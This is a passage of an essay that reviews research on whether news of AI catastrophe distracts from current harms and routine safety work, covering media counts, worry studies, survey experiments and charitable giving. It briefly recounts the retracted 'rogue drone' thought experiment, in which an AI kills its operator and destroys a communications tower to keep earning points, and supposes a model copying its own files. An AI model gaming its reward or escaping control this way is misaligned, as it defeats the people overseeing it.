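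In a headline of average length, about 15 words, each additional negative word, such as "wrong", "bad" or "awful", raised the click-through rate by 2.3%, and each positive word lowered it by 1.0%. These changes are relative to an average rate of 1.39%, so if Upworthy displayed an average headline 100,000 times, one more negative word would raise the number of clicks from 1,390 to about 1,422. Other differences in wording could matter far more. In one experiment, two headlines for the same story had rates of 0.92% and 0.21%.

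The main result has survived two checks. Matias (2024), who helped publish the Upworthy archive, reported that a fault in the site's cache had probably spoiled the random assignment in some experiments run between June 2013 and January 2014. The suspect experiments made up 22% of the archive. Robertson and colleagues repeated their analysis without them and got nearly identical results. Reiss and Roggenkamp (2025), in *A Comment on "Negativity Drives Online News Consumption"*, replaced the original word lists with two language models that judged the headlines' meaning. Negative headlines still attracted more clicks, but positive ones no longer attracted fewer.

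The findings on individual emotions fit the complaint about AI doom less well. Robertson and colleagues expected words associated with fear to attract readers, but an increase of one standard deviation in the proportion of these words lowered the odds of a click by 0.7%. Sad words raised the odds by the same amount, and angry words had no clear effect. Robertson and colleagues suggest that fear and anger may matter more for sharing, which other people can see, than for clicking, which is private. *Negative online news articles are shared more to social media* (2024) finds that people share negative articles more, but negative articles are not necessarily frightening.

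Upworthy's experiments also compared headlines for the same story, so they don't show whether an editor would do better to run a piece on human extinction or one on software patches. The results suggest that either piece would do slightly better with a more negative headline, and it is easy to describe a security hole in negative words.

### How often AI news mentions catastrophe

Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, offer the broadest count of AI risks in the news. They searched GDELT, a database that tracks news around the world, for articles in English published between January 2022 and October 2024 that contained any of 41 terms, such as "chatbot" or "facial recognition". They then narrowed the results in several steps, and each step lost articles:

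| Step | Articles remaining |
|---|---|
| Search results | 1,218,058 |
| Published by national news outlets | 235,636 |
| Outlet has a usable rating of its political leaning | 163,314 |
| Text successfully downloaded | 42,853 |
| Describes an effect of AI, good or bad | 32,439 |
| Describes at least one negative effect | 16,312 |

The download step matters most for interpreting the results, because almost three quarters of the articles that reached it were lost to paywalls, sign-up pages or dead links. The remaining articles came from free English-language pages in 27 countries, with 43% from the United States.

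GPT-4o, a language model made by OpenAI, did most of the reading. It summarised every negative impact in each article in a sentence, which produced 47,731 summaries, and then put each summary into a category. Allaham and colleagues analysed only the six broad categories that GPT-4o recognised reasonably well. Existential risks, as they use the term, include the end of the human race, loss of control over AI systems and AI that works against human interests, much the same dangers as in catastrophe narratives. These are the shares of articles that mentioned each of the five most common categories:

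| Category | Examples | All regions | North America | Europe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Societal | Job losses, election lies | 50.6% | 50.9% | 52.2% |
| Legal and rights-related | Privacy, discrimination | 32.9% | 32.9% | 34.3% |
| Cognitive | Over-reliance, mental health | 14.2% | 14.1% | 16.0% |
| Content safety | Child abuse images, hate speech | 8.3% | 7.6% | 11.5% |
| Existential | Extinction, loss of control | 7.2% | 6.7% | 9.0% |

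One article can count in several rows. The sixth category, environmental risks, appeared in only 1.9% of articles. Societal risks were about seven times as common as existential ones overall, and nearly six times as common even in Europe. Outlets on the right mentioned existential risks in 9.1% of articles, compared with 6.8% for outlets on the left.

These percentages refer only to articles that described some negative effect of AI. The 7.2% comes to about 1,180 articles, which is less than 3% of the 42,853 that the researchers downloaded. (Some of the 42,853 may have had little to do with AI, since the search terms included "virtual reality" and "weapons system".)

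The existential figure is also more likely to be too high than too low. Two of the researchers categorised 1,060 summaries by hand and labelled 38 of them existential. GPT-4o found 36 of those 38, but it also gave the label to about 12 summaries the researchers had put in other categories. If it made errors at the same rate across the whole dataset, the true share would be closer to 5.7%. The published prompt also defines existential threats as unequal access to AI, apparently because that definition was copied by mistake from the entry above. GPT-4o seems to have relied on the category's name instead, since it could hardly have found 36 of the 38 otherwise.

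Allaham and colleagues conclude that news coverage focused more on tangible present risks than on public figures' warnings about superintelligence. That seems right for ordinary coverage up to late 2024. It counts against the simplest form of the distraction hypothesis, in which the public hears about extinction instead of bias, fraud and lost jobs. If editors had dropped every article that mentioned an existential risk and given the space to current harms, coverage of those harms could have grown only modestly.

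A 34-month average can hide short spikes, though. The best-known warnings of 2023 all came within about ten weeks that spring, when existential risks' share may have been several times higher. The sample also ends almost two years before the warnings of September 2026, and none of the counts described here covers that month. To match societal risks then, existential risks would have needed about seven times their earlier share. That is conceivable for a few weeks, but checking it would require rerunning the method on that autumn's news.

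### Other measures of the coverage

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, monitors news reports of AI going wrong. Its *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts these reports into 14 themes and finds that some take up a growing share of coverage, some come and go, and others decline. The themes include synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks, privacy and health, which all cover harms that people already suffer. Because the OECD measures shares, a theme's share can fall while the number of reports about it rises, just as routine work could get a smaller share of a growing safety budget without losing funding.

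Two studies of leading newspapers seem to disagree about how dramatic AI coverage is. *Disappointment or hype?* (2026) analyses three prominent American dailies and finds a cautious tone that emphasises everyday uses and current impacts over speculative futures. The tone was more positive when a tool's developers or vendors were the only people discussing it. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes a study by João Magalhães and Rik Smit of the *New York Times*, the Dutch *De Volkskrant* and the Brazilian *Folha de S.Paulo* from June 2020 to September 2023. They found what they call technological drama, in which governments, companies, experts and citizens struggle over a technology that they all treat as inevitable. Comparisons of AI with nuclear weapons or climate change were common in all three newspapers.

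Both can be right, because an article about a present-day use of AI can still have a catastrophic tone. A reporter writing about a chatbot in schools, for example, can quote somebody who compares AI to the atom bomb. A count of topics would miss much of this drama, and if readers mainly remember the comparison, 7% understates how much of what they take away concerns catastrophe. The Manchester period also includes the spring of 2023 but not the calmer year that followed.

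Product news may crowd out AI safety work more than stories about catastrophe do. Nielsen wrote *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, a review of the research, as director of the Reuters Institute, a centre for the study of journalism at Oxford. A 2018 study by the institute found that nearly 60% of British news articles about AI centred on an industry product, initiative or announcement. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. A review of 30 published studies likewise found that coverage was largely positive about AI and framed it in economic terms. Nielsen acknowledges that some journalism emphasises extinction and diverts attention from present problems, as the independent researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt has documented, but treats this as one tendency within coverage that companies mostly lead.

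Most of those studies predate ChatGPT, and Nielsen notes that early work on British headlines about generative AI found more warnings of imminent danger. Still, for an editor in 2018 who wanted room for an article on how companies test their systems, the obvious story to cut was one about a product launch.

### Articles, front pages and readers

Allaham and colleagues count a front-page lead and a short item far down a website as one article each. Combs and Slovic also measured length, a crude sign of prominence, and found a wider gap between coverage of homicide and disease than article counts showed. Nobody made a similar measurement for existential risk in the samples above, so it could have had a large share of the front pages even with a small share of the articles.

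Readership could matter even more. If 7% of articles mention existential risk and each has twice as many readers as each article that doesn't, they would account for 13% of all reading. If each had ten times as many readers, they would account for 43%. Both multiples are invented, and the real one could be below one. Frightening words slightly reduced clicks at Upworthy, so its results give no reason to expect such words to bring a tenfold advantage. A warning from a famous person might, or a story that leads every news bulletin on the same day.

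The sample also leaves out most articles behind paywalls, which ministers, donors and laboratory directors probably read more than most people do. If the subscription press covered catastrophe more heavily than the free press, that coverage could have reached the people who set budgets even if it was a modest share of the total. The finding that three American dailies favoured current impacts is some evidence against this.

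### Coverage of routine safety work

None of these studies measured how much coverage goes to routine safety work. The closest categories include things that go wrong but not the work of fixing them.

In the hand-labelled sample from *Global Perspectives*, 129 of the 1,060 summaries concerned system and operational risks, more than three times the number that concerned existential risks. These risks included security flaws, poor performance, physical danger from malfunctions, interrupted services and the misuse of AI in critical settings. Allaham and colleagues excluded this category from the full analysis because GPT-4o recognised only about half of the cases. The paper therefore gives a global estimate for the share of coverage about existential risks, but not for the share about the failures that routine safety work mostly deals with.

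The same team came closer in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), which covers six countries over the same period and uses a different set of categories. Of the American articles that reported a negative impact, 20.0% included one in the category "AI system safety, failures, & limitations". The 20% combines two kinds of story. Allaham and colleagues note that, in this category, left-leaning outlets reported weaknesses such as ChatGPT's easily broken guardrails, while right-leaning ones concentrated on AI that could annihilate humankind.

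A more basic obstacle is that both studies used GPT-4o to extract only negative impacts. Suppose a newspaper reported that a model had copied its own files in three of 400 tests and that engineers had then fixed the fault. The data would include the copying but not the tests or the repair. Even a perfect classifier could not recover those details from the summaries.

Isch's work on causes of death suggests that it would be better to record the remedies articles mention as well as the risks. A researcher studying AI coverage could count the articles that describe a test, a patch or an incident report, and how many of those also mention catastrophe. If most did, routine work would appear to reach the news through dramatic stories. If hardly any did, the two kinds of story might be competing, or they might have separate audiences.

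A small share of coverage for routine safety work would not by itself show that catastrophe stories had displaced it. Showing displacement would require evidence that articles about routine work become rarer when catastrophe stories surge and more common again when they subside. Even then, a busy news week could explain both the surge and the drop.

What editors choose to cover directly affects one kind of routine safety work, whether or not the public reads the articles. The AI Incident Database, which collects reports of AI failures so that developers can avoid repeating them, draws many of its entries from newspaper articles, and the OECD's monitor also depends on the media. Engineers who consult these records may therefore never learn of a failure that reporters ignored.

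### The drone that killed nobody

In late May 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, spoke at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference on air combat in London. He described a simulated test in which an AI-controlled drone had to find and destroy anti-aircraft missile sites, with a human operator deciding on each strike. The drone earned points for destroying sites, and it killed the operator because refused strikes kept it from earning points. When its trainers penalised that, it destroyed the communications tower the operator used to give orders.

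The society published a summary of the conference a few days later and put the anecdote under a heading that asked whether Skynet, the murderous AI of the *Terminator* films, was already here. News sites picked it up in early June. Vice reported in its headline that a drone had gone rogue and killed its operator in a simulated Air Force test, and anyone who saw a shortened version could easily have thought a real person had died.

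The Air Force then denied that it had run any such simulation. On 2 June the society corrected its summary to say that Hamilton admitted he had misspoken. The story was a thought experiment from outside the military, and no drone, real or simulated, had attacked anyone. Hamilton maintained that the outcome was plausible and that the Air Force would not need to run the experiment to know this.

The largest error was in the officer's remark, which, as the society reported it, described a hypothetical as a test before any journalist wrote about it. Newsrooms then made the mistake of publishing the story before the Air Force had confirmed it, which was easy to do because the account was vivid and came from a senior officer.

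The choice of this story is more revealing than its distortion. The conference lasted two days and had many speakers, but this was the anecdote that spread. In its summary, the society also mentioned that Hamilton had worked on a system that automatically stops F-16 fighters from flying into the ground. Pilots had resisted the system because it took control of the aircraft, but it has saved lives. This routine safety work was described a few lines away from the killer drone, and it made no headlines.

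The thought experiment nevertheless described a real engineering problem, and some readers will have learned about it from the drone story. A system that earns points for one thing will sacrifice whatever the points leave out, and penalising one bad shortcut may only lead it to another. Engineers look for such gaps by testing the scoring rules before they rely on them. A count of articles, however, could include every report of the Air Force's denial as another story about an AI that killed its operator.

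## Whether worry about catastrophe reduces concern about other AI harms

Even a small share of news coverage can affect what people care about. Somebody who reads that AI may end humanity might worry less about fraud and biased decisions, as the distraction hypothesis predicts, or might become more suspicious of AI in general. Psychologists were studying both possibilities for other dangers long before ChatGPT.

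### The finite pool of worry

Weber (2006), in *Experience-Based and Description-Based Perceptions of Long-Term Risk*, tried to explain why climate change alarmed so few people. Making its consequences more vivid might alarm more people, but Weber warned that when people worry more about one risk, their concern about others tends to fall, "as if people had only so much capacity for worry". Psychologists call this the finite pool of worry.

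Weber's main evidence came from farmers in Argentina, who worked through two versions of an exercise in planning which crops to grow and how. In each version, they rated their worry about politics, the climate, the cost of supplies and crop prices from 0 to 10. The second version included a forecast of La Niña, a climate pattern that meant a poor growing season. Worry about the climate rose and worry about politics fell, although nothing political had changed. In both versions, farmers who worried more about politics tended to worry less about the climate, with correlations of about −0.5.

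That is weak evidence for a general law. People may give a lower answer the second time they are asked the same question, and the correlations could reflect differences in farmers' circumstances. For example, a farmer with good irrigation has less to fear from drought and may have more time to worry about taxes.

Weber also describes a "single action bias" that could matter more for routine safety work. People who worry about a danger tend to take one precaution and then stop, even when several would protect them better. Farmers who could store grain, for example, were less likely to irrigate or buy crop insurance. Weber suggests that the first precaution relieves the worry that prompted it. If a company's board behaves the same way, a frightening warning about AI might lead it to fund an impressive research team and then lose interest in the small repairs its security staff had requested.

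The COVID-19 pandemic allowed a much larger test, because almost everyone had a new worry at once. In *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, Sisco, Constantino, Weber and colleagues studied six metropolitan areas in the United States, Italy and China, and measured worry separately from attention. As worry about the virus grew, attention to climate change fell, but worry about climate change did not.

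People's self-reported worry and attention changed only slightly. The supplement to an earlier version, *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention?*, relates survey answers to the logarithm of daily COVID-19 cases. For each one-unit rise in that logarithm, worry about climate change rose by 0.01, thinking about climate change fell by 0.01, and worry about the economy rose by 0.06. The virus plainly threatened people's livelihoods, so worry may spread most easily between dangers that people see as connected.

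British evidence supports the same conclusion. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change*, surveyed the same 1,858 people in April 2019 and June 2020 and found little sign that their concern about climate change had diminished. Respondents rated climate change as a bigger threat than COVID-19. Yet the share of British tweets containing the word "climate" fell from 0.145% in the year before March 2020 to 0.064% in the following six months. Tweets about COVID-19 made up only 1.5% of the total, too few to explain that fall just by adding to the number of tweets.

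According to *Finite pool of worry and emotions in climate change tweets during COVID-19*, surveys generally support a limit on attention more strongly than a limit on worry. But tweets about climate change also expressed less fear and anger during the pandemic, so the question remains open. *Cross-crisis effects of COVID-19 on air pollution risk perception and mental stress* describes the evidence as mixed, and contrasts the finite pool of worry with affect generalisation, a rival prediction that worry about one danger increases worry about others.

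Worry about AI catastrophe seems more likely to increase concern about other AI harms than to reduce it. Extinction and deepfake fraud are dangers from the same technology, and often from the same companies, whereas a virus and a warming climate have little to do with each other. But people could keep worrying about fraud while reading and talking about it less, and surveys of worry would miss that drop in attention.

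### Five headlines about extinction

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested the distraction hypothesis for AI itself. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses and recruited 10,800 different people. Study 1 had 3,000 American participants in February 2024, Study 2 had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and Study 3 had 4,800 Americans in June.

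Each experiment had three main treatment groups and a control group. The first treatment group read five headlines, each with a few lines of text, about AI as a threat to humanity. The second read five about AI's current harms, and the third read five about its benefits. The control group saw no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the writing consistent across groups.

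Participants then rated what AI might do. In Study 1, Hoes and Gilardi asked whether AI would cause, or be capable of causing, various outcomes. They later realised that this question might mix up how likely an outcome is with how much it would matter, so in Study 2 they asked how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be if it happened. Study 3 included all three questions.

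These are the reported effects of the catastrophe headlines, in points on each scale:

| What people rated | Study | Scale | Effect | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | 0.00 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause current harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
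| Likelihood of current harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of current harms | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

An ordinary P value is the probability of a result at least this large if the headlines had no effect. The adjusted values are higher because they correct for testing dozens of hypotheses, which will produce a few low P values by chance.

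The headlines about extinction made people more inclined to believe that AI could cause a catastrophe. If anything, they also made people slightly more worried about AI's current harms. Six of the seven estimates for these harms are positive, and the only one that clearly holds after the adjustment is an increase.

Study 2 was the exception. In it, people who had read the catastrophe headlines rated the impact of current harms 0.42 points lower. The adjusted P value was 0.051, just above the usual threshold of 0.05, and the unadjusted value was below 0.005. If Hoes and Gilardi had stopped there, critics of dramatic risk narratives could reasonably have cited the experiment as support. Such a drop would also make psychological sense, because a biased hiring decision may seem minor compared with a global catastrophe.

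Study 3, which was larger, did not replicate the drop. Its reported figures imply that a fall of more than about 0.2 points in the rated impact of current harms is unlikely, at least among Americans who take online surveys. A simple average of the two studies gives a fall of about 0.15 points, too small to distinguish from no change. The studies also differed in ways that might matter. Half of the participants in Study 2 were British, and everyone in that study rated only one randomly chosen current harm, while participants in Study 3 rated all of them.

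The impact scale may not measure severity well. In Study 3, participants considered current harms more likely than catastrophe but rated the impact of the two as roughly equal. Since the catastrophe was on the scale of human extinction, this suggests that many people gave similar ratings to anything that sounded serious.

The experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make people care much less about current harms. They are weaker evidence about which concerns people would give up if they had to choose, because a participant could rate every danger a ten. In the first two studies, Hoes and Gilardi also asked people to rank outcomes, which forces a choice, but they based their published conclusion about distraction on the ratings. Their participants had also lived through a year of warnings about AI before the experiments began, so the results show the effect of five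 more headlines rather than the effect of all the warnings in 2023.

### Searches, followers and grants after the spring of 2023

Erich Grunewald looked for signs of that wave in late 2023. Grunewald works in AI governance and is closer to the people who worry about extinction than to their critics. Grunewald quoted about ten confident statements that existential risk was a distraction, along with a few equally confident denials, and complained that hardly anyone on either side had checked.

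The most ambitious part of Grunewald's analysis used Google searches from January 2022 onwards. It assumed that general interest in AI drives searches about both existential risk and other AI topics, and that searches about existential risk may affect searches about the other topics. It also assumed that the other influences on each kind of search are independent of those on the rest. If these assumptions hold, one can adjust for general interest in AI and treat the remaining association as the effect of existential risk searches on the others.

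Four of the 14 estimates were distinguishable from zero, two positive and two negative. The table lists these four and the estimate for algorithmic bias, all in standard deviations. The last column compares searches after the spring 2023 warnings with searches between ChatGPT's launch and those warnings.

| Search topic | Estimated effect of interest in existential risk | 95% interval | Change after the warnings |
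|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright | −0.3 | −0.44 to −0.10 | +1.3 |
| AI ethics | −0.1 | −0.24 to −0.02 | +1.0 |
| Algorithmic bias | +0.2 | −0.03 to +0.39 | +0.5 |
| Algorithmic Justice League, a campaign group | +0.3 | +0.06 to +0.49 | +0.3 |
| Emily Bender, a linguist critical of AI hype | +0.4 | +0.20 to +0.59 | −0.1 |

Copyright is the example that best supports the distraction hypothesis. People searched for it much more after the warnings than before, but by the model's estimate, they would have searched for it even more if extinction had not been in the news.

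The assumption of independence is hard to believe, though. If a big copyright lawsuit happened to begin in a quiet month for extinction news, the model would attribute the burst of searches partly to that quiet. Several news events in 2023 featured both Bender and the extinction debate, which would have the opposite effect. Grunewald admits that the model is surely wrong in some respects and calls the result weak evidence.

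Grunewald also used cruder measures. Prominent critics who focus on current harms gained Twitter followers at least as fast during the wave of warnings as before it, and Whittaker and Bender gained them in sudden jumps. In August 2023, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League a three-year grant of $1.33 million, compared with a five-year grant of $570,000 in 2021. These observations make an immediate collapse in support implausible. But foundations can take months to approve a grant, so the August grant may reflect priorities from before the warnings. The critics might also have gained even more followers and money without the warnings.

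Later search data suggest that public interest in extinction was too low to displace much concern about other harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, report that searches for "AI extinction" remained extremely low despite the open letters of 2023 and the summit that followed. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through two years of warnings about humanity, until press coverage of suicides linked to chatbots, including a child's, raised them in late August 2025. These data predate the much louder warnings of September 2026, and assessing the effect of those would require repeating Grunewald's analysis.

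### The argument in premises

Most critics state the distraction argument in a sentence or two, which makes it hard to see where it might fail. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct it as follows:

1. Talk of existential risk from AI has four effects:
   - it increases hype and investment
   - it lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation
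   - it helps companies to steer public discussion towards future risks
   - it leads politicians to concentrate on future AI in their legislation
2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the real harms that AI causes today.
3. Therefore it distracts from those harms.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone defending talk of existential risk has to reject at least one of them. Swoboda and colleagues ask whether each alleged effect is happening, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would take anything away from efforts to address current harms.

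Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion, while warnings of extinction multiplied. Swoboda and colleagues think the success of ChatGPT explains both, because it attracted investors and also frightened researchers. They also doubt that AI executives owe their influence to fear of extinction. Tobacco and energy companies also had plenty of access to politicians, even though they usually played down the risks of their products.

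They point to legislation in California, where Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. That example counts against the idea that the governor was preoccupied with catastrophe, but it can't show whether he would have signed stronger laws on current harms if nobody had mentioned extinction.

Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the argument that worry about catastrophe distracts from other AI harms is largely unsupported, but concede that some distraction is possible. Someone worried about current harms may want developers to remove biased and toxic material from training data, while someone worried about a superintelligence may think this would achieve nothing. If both want the same engineers, one of them won't get them. Uuk, a co-author, works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause, and some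 of the paper's evidence comes from Grunewald, so the paper adds less independent support than it seems to.

The reconstruction also makes the critics' position easier to refute, because it combines four effects into one premise that fails if any of them is missing. A critic needs only one way that talk of doom leads to neglect of other harms. They could argue only that companies use distant dangers to change the subject, without making any claim about investment or legislation.

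Calling worry about catastrophe a "distraction" also implies that catastrophe matters less than other AI harms. In *Big bang, low bar*, Price (2024) replies to the *Nature* editorial that the worse a possible disaster would be, the less probable it has to be before we can safely ignore it. A 1 in 10,000 chance of losing all eight billion people, for example, has the same expected toll as the certain death of 800,000. Price accepts that time and money are finite, but thinks the size of the stakes should affect how we divide them.

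One objection to this principle is that a big enough imagined disaster could justify almost any precaution, however unlikely the disaster. Price answers that the probabilities experts give for an AI catastrophe are far from tiny. But we can't decide where the next million dollars should go from the expected toll alone, because that depends on what the money would achieve. Spending it on a small danger that engineers know how to fix can do more good than spending it on a huge one that nobody knows how to reduce. Still, Price's argument means that critics who call a shift of attention a mistake need a view on how likely catastrophe is. Grunewald came to much the same conclusion, and thought the debate about distraction was drawing attention away from the debate about the size of the risks.

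### Distracted institutions

A government can neglect a danger that its citizens still worry about. Domínguez Hernández, Katell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models* that Britain's AI safety summit and the G7's Hiroshima process on AI prioritized speculative catastrophes and a narrow, technical idea of safety. They call the result a "visibility gap" between real consequences and speculative risks.

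Their paper, which appeared before Hoes and Gilardi's, describes something that the experiments couldn't have detected. A summit has a fixed number of sessions, and a few officials decide what to put in them. One adviser's fear of extinction might fill an agenda even if five headlines leave 10,800 members of the public unmoved. News coverage can add to this. American data from 1996 to 2006 indicate that each additional story on a topic had a greater effect on congressional hearings during a media storm, when coverage of that topic had suddenly surged.

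Domínguez Hernández and colleagues support their claim about governance mostly by citing other critics. They reviewed 167 academic papers and identified 14 categories of risk and harm. A substantial number of those papers dealt with bias and discrimination, so researchers at least had not abandoned current harms. Measuring the effect of catastrophe warnings on governance would require coding summit agendas and the texts of laws in the same way, then estimating what they would have contained without the warnings. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, compare the review with the experiments and sensibly conclude that the case for distraction among individuals is now weaker, but that the experiments do not settle what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulation.

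Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist known for criticising AI hype, is more confident. When Hoes and Gilardi's paper came out, he said publicly that he had been wrong about distraction and had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He distinguished individuals' opinions from the coalitions that influence policy, and thought that neither had suffered. He thought that people worried about safety and those worried about ethics had often benefited from each other's efforts since the American executive order of 2023, although they seldom wanted to work together. His view carries some weight because he used to believe the opposite, but it is still one observer's interpretation.

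### Which warnings move people to act

This question matters to campaigners because they must decide which danger to talk about. In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 short messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans. The researchers come from advocacy and campaign organisations that want stronger regulation of AI, and they wanted to know what would get people to sign a petition or contact a representative. Each participant answered 15 questions, each time choosing the most and least compelling of four randomly selected messages.

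Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children and then weapons of mass destruction, which ranked ahead of inequality and mental health. Existential risk came last overall and last or second to last in most demographic groups, but it ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

This shows which framing people find most compelling, but the distraction hypothesis is about whether hearing one framing makes people care less about another. The method also only compares messages with each other, so the one ranked last could still persuade many people. Each theme had only three messages, and one odd line about AI as a therapist pulled down the whole average for mental health.

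Messages about weapons of mass destruction, which are catastrophe narratives in the sense used here because they involve mass death, did better than messages on two themes about everyday life. People may respond better to a catastrophe they can picture. If so, a story about AI and a bioweapon could compete with current harms for public support more effectively than a story about a superintelligence.

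The results weaken one version of the crowding-out complaint. If warnings of extinction do little to make the public demand action, they are unlikely to have diverted much public pressure from other causes. Any diversion would have to happen mainly among the smaller group who find such warnings convincing, which includes many of the researchers, donors and executives who decide what safety work gets done.

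### An experiment with a budget to divide

None of these studies measured support for routine safety work. Hoes and Gilardi compared catastrophe with current harms and recorded people's opinions after they had briefly seen headlines. The searches and grants Grunewald examined also concerned current harms and the people who campaign against them. Someone might remain just as worried about fraud and still prefer to fund a theory of superintelligence over tests that would stop a chatbot from helping fraudsters.

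Ratings of concern may be a poor guide to how people would divide a budget among AI harms. In one economic experiment, giving people information about one attribute of their options made their choices 69% more responsive to that attribute and 10% less responsive to the others. Most participants already knew the information, so it worked mainly by redirecting their attention. A warning about extinction could likewise redirect the attention of someone dividing a budget, even if it didn't change their ratings of concern.

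A better experiment would give each participant $100 to divide and pay out a random selection of their choices, so that the decisions had consequences. Participants would first split the money between making AI safer and a cause unrelated to AI, such as a children's hospital. They would then divide the AI money among routine work (testing models, logging incidents and patching security holes), research on how to control a future superintelligence, and help for people whom AI has already harmed. Including the unrelated cause would let researchers see whether a warning increased the total given to AI, which would otherwise be fixed at $100.

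Before dividing the money, each participant would read one of four articles of equal length:

- a report on AI that mentions no danger
- a report on fraud and biased decisions
- a warning of extinction that offers no remedy
- the same warning, with a paragraph on engineers who test models for the dangerous behaviour

The AI report that mentions no danger would be a better control than no headlines, because it would separate the effect of the warning from the effect of reading about AI. Comparing the two versions of the warning would test whether a dramatic story can lead people to fund unglamorous work when it names that work as the remedy.

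Suppose the average choices came out like this (the numbers are invented):

| Article | Given to AI safety | Share for routine work | Amount for routine work |
|---|---|---|---|
| No danger | $40 | 50% | $20 |
| Extinction, no remedy | $50 | 30% | $15 |
| Extinction, with testing | $50 | 60% | $30 |

Both warnings would have raised total spending on AI safety by $10. The one without a remedy would have cut spending on routine work by $5, while the one that described testing would have raised it by $10. A survey that measured only how worried people were might have shown no difference between the two warnings.

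If the amounts people gave to routine work had a standard deviation of $20, about 700 participants per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of $3. The experiment's four groups would then need about 2,800 people, slightly fewer than took part in Hoes and Gilardi's first study. Asking the same people to divide another $100 a month later would show whether the effect lasted.

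Repeating the experiment with people who set real safety budgets would be harder but more useful. With only 100 people per group, it could reliably detect differences of about $8 or more. After participants divide the money, the researchers should also ask them whether they think testing and security could contain a superintelligence. Korman's account implies that the warning without a remedy would take money from routine work mainly among those who answer no.

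## How donors, voters and managers treat disasters and prevention

Economists have tracked how money moves after disasters unrelated to AI. Their findings help to separate two explanations for why prevention is neglected. One is that dramatic causes take its resources. If so, spending on prevention should fall when a dramatic cause appears and recover when interest fades. The other is that people neglect prevention regardless, because they don't see the accidents it avoids, in which case it should be short of money in quiet years too.

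### What other charities lose after a disaster

Deryugina and Marx (2020), in *Is the Supply of Charitable Donations Fixed?*, used tornadoes to test whether Americans divide a fixed sum among charities. Nobody can predict where a tornado will strike, so a year with a deadly tornado should not differ from other years in anything else that affects giving. They combined tax records from about 27,000 postal areas between 2002 and 2017 with the paths of 327 deadly tornadoes. On average, each killed four people and destroyed more than $50 million worth of property.

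They focused on people who lived in the same state as a tornado but more than 20 miles from its path, because closer residents may have lost income or helped with food and labour that tax returns don't record. For each area, they compared giving in years with and without a deadly tornado elsewhere in the state, adjusting for national changes and local trends.

Each additional death raised donations to all causes by about $2.2 million. The standard error is $1.09 million, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about $0.1 million to $4.3 million.

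Total donations rose, so the pool of donations isn't completely fixed. Some charities could still have lost donations, because a net rise of $2.2 million would also result if donors gave $3 million more to tornado victims and $0.8 million less to everyone else. Deryugina and Marx therefore checked the tax returns of charities in the areas where the donors lived, and found no significant fall in their income. In an earlier version, with a lower estimate of just over $1 million per death, they ruled out substitution rates above 16%, or about 16 cents lost by other charities for each extra dollar. They could not check charities in other states, so some national organisations may have lost more.

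Annual tax records also can't show when people gave. In *Lift and Shift*, Scharf, Smith and Ottoni-Wilhelm (2022) used daily records from accounts that people in Britain open to manage their giving. Between June 2009 and July 2014, 107,559 account holders made 4.5 million donations to more than 80,000 charities. In that time the Disasters Emergency Committee, an umbrella group of 13 large relief charities, launched six national appeals for disasters abroad. The researchers estimated how far donations in each of the 20 weeks after an appeal differed from their usual level. Because the appeals began at different times of year, the researchers could adjust for seasonal habits. They assumed that any other coincidences in timing would average out across the six appeals.

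Donations to the committee and its members rose sharply and were back to normal within 15 weeks. Donations to all other charities rose too, for about five weeks. They then fell below their usual level, so over the full 20 weeks the other charities received about as much as they would have without the appeal.

Suppose a cancer charity normally receives £100 a week. For five weeks after an appeal it receives £110 a week, and for the next five it receives £90, so its ten-week total is still £1,000. Somebody who looked only at the first five weeks would conclude that the appeal had brought the charity an extra £50, while looking only at the last five would suggest a £50 loss. A real loss would be five weeks at £90 with no extra money before or after. Similarly, if a foundation postpones its grants for model testing by six months to deal with a frightening new report, a researcher who stops counting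 too early will record the delay as a loss.

Scharf and colleagues explain the pattern by "warm glow", the satisfaction people get from giving. They argue that it could arise only if donors treat the satisfaction of giving to the appeal as a partial substitute for the satisfaction of other gifts, and giving now as a partial substitute for giving later. So the causes do compete in donors' minds, even though donors gave enough extra money that the other charities didn't lose overall.

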